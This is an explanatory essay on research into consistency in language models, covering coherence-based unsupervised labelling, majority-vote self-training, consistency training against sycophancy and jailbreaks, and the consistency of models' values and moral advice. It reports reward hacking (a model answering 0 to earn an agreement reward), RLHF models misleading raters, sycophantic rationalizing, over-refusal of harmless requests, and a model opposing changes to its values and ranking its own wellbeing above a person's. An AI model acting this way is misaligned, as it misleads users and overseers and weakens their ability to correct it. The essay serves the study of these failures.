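Internal coherence maximization asks for more than agreement between a statement and its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use it to label a set of claims as true or false without human help. They score a set of labels by U = αP − I. P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α determines how much predictability matters relative to contradictions. There are too many possible sets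 of labels to try them all, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few claims at random, usually eight.
2. Choose another claim, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more likely in light of the others.
4. If this causes a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the two claims and pick the one with the highest score.
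5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the process continues.

The method repeats steps 2 to 5, sometimes correcting a label it assigned earlier. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. One is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another is the reverse. The third is that cheating on a test of computer code is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth is the reverse. Avoiding contradictions requires accepting one claim from each pair, which leaves four possibilities. A model trained on human writing will most naturally accept the claims in favour of honesty and correct code, because both fit the concept of harmlessness it has learned. Accepting the claims in favour of lying and cheating would also avoid contradictions,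 so the choice between them depends on that concept.

The table shows how accurate models were when they learned from different labels.

| Task | The method's labels | Correct labels | One person's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | – |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | – |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | – | 65.5% |
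| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

For the blog posts, Wen and colleagues also asked five people to guess the labels. Their guesses were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test questions, much less accurate than the model's.

In the third task, the reply counted as right was the one that a majority of four people preferred. The method predicted the majority's opinion better than one person's labels did, which is useful but doesn't show that the majority was right. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Another Claude-based system judged it about as good overall as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels. Wen and colleagues' assistant scored higher on conversation and safety and lower on maths and code.

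The method can't find a standard that the model has no basis for predicting. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used the method to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing. The contradiction check matters more in some tasks than in others. Without it, the method can get a high score by giving every claim the same label, since each label is then easy to predict from the rest. This happened almost every time in the task about helpful replies, but rarely in the one about misconceptions.

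Later work makes the results look less impressive. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained models on their own first guesses after removing contradictions between them, and this almost matched training on correct labels for maths and for helpful replies. In the replies task, showing the model a single example with a random label was enough to bring it within one percentage point of its performance with correctly labelled examples. The models apparently needed little more than a reminder of what the task was.

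Shrivastava and colleagues also found that some of the correct answers may have leaked into the misconceptions task. Its consistency check required two answers to a question to have the same label whenever both were actually true or both were actually false. If all the answers to a question were false, a model could label them all correctly by recognizing one obvious falsehood. When Shrivastava and colleagues reran the original program on the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone using the method because they lacked correct labels would not have known when to stop the program.

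*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods like this work when the model, before the extra training, is already a good approximation of whatever produced the data. Similarly, agreement among witnesses is a reason to trust them only if each has some credibility to begin with.

The danger is that some property other than truth may be more prominent in the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods, including contrast-consistent search and a less compute-intensive relative of internal coherence maximization. One test used political statements whose accuracy was unrelated to whether they leaned left or right. When the task was to label the statements as accurate or inaccurate, nearly every method gave labels that matched political leaning better than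 accuracy.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Consistency can also serve as a reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers the same question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches its most common one. The paper builds on the finding that a model's most common answer tends to be more accurate than a single attempt.

Such training can help at first. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 70 of them its most common answer is right, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 30 its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 20% of the time. Its accuracy is therefore 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%. But it now never gets the other 30 questions right, and it could have reached 70% without any training by generating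 many answers to each question and choosing the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that a reward of this kind pushes a model towards its most likely answer whether or not that answer is correct.

Training can also make a model agree with itself for reasons unrelated to the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained on science problems with a reward for agreement among its attempts. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. It received the full reward both times because all its attempts agreed.

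Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a model trained on majority answers to competition maths problems came to agree with itself much faster than one trained on correct answers, but this didn't make it more accurate. Some newer methods check whether correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervene before a wrong majority takes over. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these safeguards help, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when majority answers can replace correct ones in training, and describes that question as unsettled.

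### Resisting flattery and jailbreaks

Majority voting treats a model's most frequent answer as the right one, whereas consistency training uses the answer the model gives under favourable conditions. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tests the method on two common problems. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A jailbreak is a way of wording a harmful request so that a model grants it after refusing the plain version, for instance by presenting it as a role-playing game.

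Suppose a model correctly answers 4 when someone asks what 2 + 2 is, but answers 5 if the person mentions that they like the answer 5. The researchers record the model's answer to the plain question and train it to respond the same way when the remark is included. A second version trains the model's activations to match, rather than its written answers. Because the model supplies the reference answers, developers don't have to write new ones whenever they change the model or their guidelines.

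Both versions reduced sycophancy without making models less accurate on ordinary questions. Training on written answers worked much better against jailbreaks. On one set of tests, it cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous. The table gives averages over two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests.

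| What training makes consistent | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |

Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training would reduce the unnecessary refusals, but they did not test this.

Consistency alone doesn't explain the success against jailbreaks. A model that explained how to build a bomb whether asked plainly or through a role-playing game would also be consistent. The researchers avoided this by keeping only examples in which the model refused the plain request but granted the disguised one, and training it to refuse both. They acknowledge that without this filtering, the method could make a model consistently unsafe. In effect, people decided which of the two responses was right, and the training extended that decision to new wordings.

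In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) investigated what models learn from this kind of training. They applied four versions of it to two fairly small models, using multiple-choice questions with hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Before training, on questions they got wrong without a hint, the models followed both correct and wrong hints more than half the time. After training, they followed both much less, and the influence of correct hints fell by about as much as that of wrong ones (the difference was between −2 and +7 percentage points).

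This isn't surprising, because a model can fully meet the training objective by ignoring every hint, and four fifths of the hints in training were wrong. Gupta and colleagues tried adjusting the reference answers according to whether the hint was right, but this mostly made the model worse at resisting wrong hints. The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. Every hint in training came before the question, and two of the four versions barely reduced the influence of a wrong hint at the end.

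It is reasonable for a model to ignore a hint that comes without an argument if users know no more than the model does. But a doctor who tells a model which diagnosis she believes is giving it some evidence, even if she doesn't explain why, and a model that always gives the answer it would have given anyway can't use that evidence. In a test that included only wrong hints, this loss would look like an improvement. Gupta and colleagues also mention an experiment by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

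### Training on measured results

Developers could instead reward a model for correct answers. The model that answered 0 to everything would then have received almost no reward. This works well in areas such as maths, where developers can compare an answer with a known solution. But most tasks have no known solution, so developers have to reward something else they can measure, and a model may learn to score well on that measure instead of doing what they wanted.

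Human approval is one of the most common substitutes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Jiaxin Wen, who also led the work on internal coherence maximization, studied this training with other colleagues in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025). Canavan and colleagues report that it can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

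For example, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and its raters approve of every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, for a total of 60 + 8 = 68 approvals. If the model learns to argue so well that the raters approve of three fifths of its wrong answers, the total rises to 60 + 24 = 84. The model gains 16 approvals without becoming more accurate, and its mistakes are harder to notice.

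Developers could instead train a model on easy questions with reliable answers and hope that it applies the same standard to harder ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. With the larger of two models, it scored 0.87, where chance is 0.5. No method that learned without correct labels scored above 0.75 when all or nearly all of its training examples were safe. With the smaller model, the probe scored only 0.67. When used to judge the accuracy of political statements, it too followed their political leaning rather than their accuracy.

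Outcome-first training can therefore fail in much the same way as consistency-first training, but its failures may be easier to discover. Developers who suspect that raters are approving convincing mistakes can have experts with more time rate a sample of the answers, then compare the two sets of ratings. By contrast, the model that answers 0 every time looks perfect if developers measure only its agreement with itself. But the experts' ratings help only if the experts can recognize a right answer, and the main reason for trying consistency training was that sometimes nobody can recognize one.

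### Whether values fit together as facts do

Using consistency in this way makes the most sense if the right answers fit together better than the wrong ones. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) argues that this is a reasonable hope for facts but probably not for values. He begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that there is "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world" and that lies don't fit into it.

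Facts about the same world support each other, so a model could use what it has learned to infer what it hasn't. For example, if a three-by-three grid contains a single cross, which is in the middle row but not in the middle or right-hand square, it must be in the left-hand square. A model could also use contradictions to find errors, as a detective does when several witnesses agree on a false story that eventually contradicts something she has established. But this method depends on her having established that fact. Queloz accepts that two sets of statements may be equally coherent, and suggests using especially trustworthy sources to choose between them.

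For values, Queloz draws on pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who think that there are many distinct values, that some of them unavoidably conflict, and that no common scale measures them all. For example, honesty may require telling a friend that his novel is bad, while kindness requires keeping quiet. Unlike a conflict between two beliefs about geography, this conflict needn't involve a mistake, and whoever has to choose may reasonably regret what he gave up. Making a model's values consistent by deleting one side of such conflicts would make its picture of morality less accurate. The model also couldn't work out how much kindness matters from what it has learned about honesty.

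Queloz concludes that people can't leave such decisions to a model. Someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting may know every relevant consideration and still have to decide which matter most to her. A model might predict her decision, but she would still have to decide whether to act on it.

Utilitarians would reject the premise, because they think all values are forms of one value, such as the satisfaction of preferences. Kantians would say that if someone can't fulfil two apparent duties together, at least one was never a real duty. A better reply to Queloz, which depends on neither theory, is that "honesty is a reason to tell him" and "kindness is a reason not to" don't contradict each other, just as a house can be attractive for its garden and unattractive for its price. There would be a contradiction only if the friend ought, all things considered, both to tell him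 and not to tell him. A consistent account of morality could therefore include both reasons, along with the regret.

This reply answers the charge of inconsistency but not Queloz's point about filling gaps. Filling gaps requires one value judgement to be evidence for another. Internal coherence maximization provides some evidence that this happens, because it predicted which replies people would find more helpful and harmless somewhat better than labels from a single person did. People's values apparently have enough of a pattern for a model to learn. But opinions can follow a pattern because people share a prejudice. A model that had read only the writings of slaveholders might accurately predict what another slaveholder would say about slavery.

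Confidence scores may also fail to show when a model moves from facts to values. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about how things ought to be. They wanted methods to be confident about the maths and to give the political claims scores near the middle. Several methods recognized correct solutions well, but every one that learned without correct labels for the task was about as confident about the political claims as about the maths. The researchers admit that the mixture was artificial, but someone who saw only the scores would have had little reason to treat the political claims with more caution.

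## How consistent the values of language models are, and should be

Developers may get consistent models without training for consistency. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the losses in money-pump arguments put some pressure on any system with preferences to make those preferences consistent. A system might notice that its preferences conflict and revise them. Its makers might revise them, or keep only the systems that get good results. Or consistent systems might outcompete inconsistent ones.

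### Pressure towards coherence

Grace imagines an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership included.

As Rohin Shah pointed out, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so an observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this series of deals. Grace replies that the assistant's reasons matter as well as its behaviour. If it wanted both to get a good membership and to save money, but weighed these differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, however its behaviour looks from outside. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the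 same, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agree.

Grace also expects systems that remove their internal conflicts to pursue their aims more forcefully. An agent that takes 60 steps towards an outcome and 40 away from it makes 20 steps of progress, whereas a consistent agent would make 100. The extra progress is good if the outcome is worth having but dangerous if it isn't, so Grace thinks pressure towards coherence also increases risk, at least weakly.

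The pressure to become coherent may be too weak to matter. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page written mainly by Grace, lists the conditions under which this pressure would change a system from within. The system must be able to detect the conflict in its preferences and change them, and the likely loss must be large enough to be worth avoiding. The system must also treat that loss as a reason to become coherent. Grace doubts elsewhere that an incoherent agent must do so. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, but they still violate the axioms in Allais's problem.

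DragonGod, in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, doubts that training produces agents with a single fixed utility function. On this view, training strengthens whatever ways of thinking led to good scores, so a trained system has many values, each of which influences its decisions only in some situations. Animals also seem to have many values. Evolution selected for reproduction, but people value friendship and play for their own sake. DragonGod calls the argument low-confidence speculation.

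One commenter suggested a middle position in which agents gradually stop their values from interfering with each other but don't adopt one utility function for everything, because that would mean giving up things they now value. This seems the most plausible forecast, and it resembles Bales's view that agents would remove the inconsistencies that harm them most. Another commenter pointed out that such agents could still build a successor that maximized a single function.

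### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether more capable models have more coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 23 language models to choose between two at a time by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each event. A model that always answered "A" would choose each event half the time, which the method treats as indifference.

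They then gave each event x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for some randomness in the model's choices. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If x averages 1 and y averages 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18, the fraction is 0.6/0.6 = 1, so the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The better the match, the more coherent the preferences.

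The match improved as models became larger. Circular preferences among three events, like those of the academic with three contracts, fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

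Some of the values were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each. If two countries have the same a but b is 2.3a higher for the first, one life in the first is worth ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less favourable to having their values changed, but also more opposed to gaining power by force.

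The curve is also morally odd, because it makes going from 100 lives to 1,000 no more valuable than going from 1 to 10. As with Caligula, all of this could still be coherent.

Coherence at one moment also doesn't guarantee consistency over time. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums later closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, a pattern common in people, and the fit was better in larger models. Suppose an agent divides any sum by 1 + 0.1n, where n is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which is worth only $982 to it. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months, worth $470, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth $455. A single utility function describes all its choices today, but if it still discounts this way a year later, it will want to switch to the $1,000.

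Mazeika and colleagues also tried replacing a model's values. They simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles from US census data and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the assembly's preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. It named its own highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. If the assembly's values are better, the training improved the model but made it a little less consistent by this measure.

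### Changed wording and small improvements

The questions allowed only two answers, so a model couldn't say that lives in every country count equally. If it had no real preference, a slight effect of irrelevant wording could decide its answer and look like a value. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raise a similar doubt about surveys of models' cultural values. They tested whether the results reflect the model or the survey's design, and whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. They found significant limitations in such surveys and recommend checking whether results hold when the method changes.

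The wording of a question doesn't always much affect the values a language model expresses. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to several large models. The models gave fairly similar answers when the researchers rephrased or translated a question, and they were about as consistent as 165 human participants. They were less consistent about controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than about uncontroversial ones, and the researchers leave open whether that is bad.

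A harder test is whether a model's choices extend sensibly to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 events from Mazeika and colleagues' list and arranged each in a ladder with three better and three worse versions. One ladder runs from ten minutes of faint contentment to ten minutes of the most intense happiness someone has ever felt. The researchers then compared every step with 30 other events, such as saving an alligator's life. As the happiness increases, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it over saving the alligator. In an example from the paper's web summary, GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to choose the happiness at two points as it increased.

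When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared the steps with an outside event, their choices kept all seven steps in order only 59.5% of the time. Among three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, size explained little. "Reasoning" means the model works through the question in writing before it answers.

| Version of GPT-5.4 | In order, without reasoning | In order, with reasoning |
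|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning usually raised models' scores, though it lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Models did worst on religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text.

These results conflict less with *Utility Engineering* than they seem to. A ladder has six steps up, and one mistake puts it out of order. If mistakes were independent, a model that got 92% of steps right would get about 60% of ladders fully in order. Three events picked at random also tend to be further apart in value than neighbouring steps on a ladder, so they are easier to rank. The models seem to have rough rankings that become unreliable when the differences in value are small.

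The ladder test is also easier for a model with extreme preferences. A model that always saved the alligator would rightly pass, because that preference is consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, and its choices changed unusually little from one step to the next. The results most clearly weaken the claim that coherence grows with model size.

### Systematic and random errors

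If a model does something its developers didn't intend, it may be steadily pursuing the wrong aim or just behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much each contributes. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose several models have to estimate a number whose true value is 10:

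| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 14 or 16, equally often | 25 | 1 | 26 | 4% |
| 10 or 12, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The last model is by far the best, and its answers vary no more than those of the model above it, but its error-incoherence is much higher. Error-incoherence can therefore rise because a model has corrected its systematic mistakes faster than its random ones.

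Hägele and colleagues used related formulas for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This might be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more random.

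Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made less random errors on easy questions but more random errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. Larger versions reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned what to aim for sooner than how to reach it reliably.

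Averaging several answers reduces only random errors. If the second model in the table averaged four independent answers, its expected error would fall from 16 to 4, but the first model's average would still be 14. Training a model on its own majority answers has the same limit.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they chose tasks with clear targets and, they believe, no serious mismatch between what developers wanted and what they rewarded. They worry that bias would come to account for most of the error as models improve if there were such a mismatch. They also tested models from 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. For values, the larger difficulty is that nobody can calculate bias without an agreed right answer.

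### Moral advice that depends on how people ask

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested language models' moral advice without assuming any right answers. They wrote 48,000 conversations around 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. In each, a simulated user described the dilemma, gave one reason for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. The researchers varied the order of the two reasons, whether they came in one message or two, and whether the user stated a view. Another model rated the advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

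Three of the four models moved towards the user's view, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Individual shifts were as large as 1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 did not shift significantly. Reversing the order of the reasons switched the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and splitting the reasons across two messages switched it in 10% to 24%. When the reasons came in separate messages, the later one tended to count for more.

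Order shouldn't matter, so recommendations that switch with it are good evidence of a flaw. The user's view, however, may be relevant. Someone deciding whether to leave a job to care for a parent may learn something about what she values by noticing which way she leans, and an adviser could reasonably take that into account. Models that shifted more also used more language that rationalized the user's choice, which is more worrying. Such a model doesn't tell the user that her preference changed its recommendation, so she may think the recommendation is independent support for her choice.

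Tennant and colleagues also checked whether models responded to new information. Remarks about the weather rightly had no effect, while relevant new facts moved the advice by up to 0.66 points in everyday dilemmas. Claude, the model that best resisted the user's opinion, also responded least to relevant facts. In dilemmas that an AI agent might face, new reasons in favour of acting moved its advice by only 0.15 points. This may have been appropriate caution, but a test of steadiness alone wouldn't distinguish caution from stubbornness.

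In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) reported much larger inconsistencies. They asked three fairly small models to reason as utilitarians, as followers of moral rules, or as virtue ethicists, who judge actions by the character they express. For each approach and scenario, they asked three variants of a question, translated the answers into formal logic and checked pairs of answers for contradictions. The proportion of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78%.

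Each model had to keep to one moral theory, so disagreements between theories can't explain the contradictions. But the variants raised slightly different moral tensions, and a utilitarian should recommend lying in one case and honesty in another if the consequences differ. Some of the contradictions may come from these differences, or from turning loosely worded advice into strict logical rules. Nokhiz and colleagues argue that developers can't align a model with human values until it is coherent. That goes too far if it means coherence has to come first, since a model could learn better values and become more consistent at the same time.

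### The case for strict consistency

Some tests assume that a good model keeps the same views. VAL-Bench (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains 115,000 pairs of questions based on Wikipedia's accounts of controversies. The questions in each pair present opposing sides of an issue, and a well-aligned model should express similar views in response to both.

One argument for this standard is that people need to predict what a model will do. Ajayi and colleagues say that we can trust an agent only if its values are both reasonable and coherent. If its choice in one situation is no guide to its choice in a similar one, we can't rely on it in untested situations, even if all its choices so far have been acceptable. This argument is strong when models act without supervision. It implies that consistency is valuable for its results, and only when combined with reasonable values.

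Equal treatment is another reason for models to be consistent. If a model helps a hospital decide who gets the last bed, two patients with the same needs should have the same chance, regardless of the order in which their doctors list the facts. Either decision might be defensible by itself, but a patient who loses because of the order has a legitimate complaint. Here the fault does lie in the combination of decisions, as defenders of the defect view say it does in incoherent attitudes. But the combination is bad because it is unfair to the patient, and a hospital that used two different models would owe the patients the same explanation.

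Consistency is also easier to check than correctness. Tennant and colleagues compare a model that changes its verdict on a dilemma for no good reason to one that says 3 + 1 is 4 but 1 + 3 is 5. We can tell that something is wrong without agreeing on the answer to the dilemma. But the check doesn't identify which verdict to keep. *SaGE* (2024), which introduced an early measure of moral consistency, reports that models' consistency was not directly related to their accuracy. A model that always answered "it depends" would never switch its recommendation, but it would be useless as an adviser.

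### Justified exceptions

Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues reject the assumption behind such tests in *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes justified and desirable. They would keep consistency as a norm but let a model depart from it when the model has recognizable moral or contextual reasons and makes them transparent. They think benchmarks that treat consistency as good without qualification are misguided and may do harm.

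How much this changes depends on what counts as inconsistent. Suppose a model tells someone to keep a promise to meet a friend, then tells her to break it when she learns that her child has had an accident. Tennant and colleagues use this example to show how advice should change, and they wouldn't call it a failure. The two pieces of advice are consistent once we take the accident into account, as are the choices of Amartya Sen's polite guest, who declines an apple only when it is the last one. If every justified exception works this way, a strict standard that accounted for all relevant differences would permit the same behaviour.

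Other exceptions are harder to explain away. Moore and colleagues point out that a model simulating the users of a social network should give varied answers, because real users disagree. When a dilemma has equally good reasons on both sides, a model giving advice might also do better to give different people different answers than to push millions of them the same way. And if Queloz is right that values conflict and don't form a single system, two judgements may each be well founded even though nobody can state a principle that covers both. Forcing the model to follow one principle could then make some of its advice worse.

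The same freedom would be dangerous in the hospital, where patients compete for something and need a rule they can hold the hospital to. So it seems sensible to demand more consistency from a model when it allocates benefits or acts alone than when it helps someone think through a personal decision.

Transparency is the weakest part of the proposal, because a model can give a respectable reason that had no influence on its answer. The rationalizing language that Tennant and colleagues found is a warning of this risk. But developers can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. If a model says it advised breaking the promise because the child was hurt, they can repeat the conversation with the child unharmed. If it still advises breaking the promise, the accident didn't decide its answer. The test can't show whether a child's accident is a good reason to break a promise, so people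 still have to judge that.
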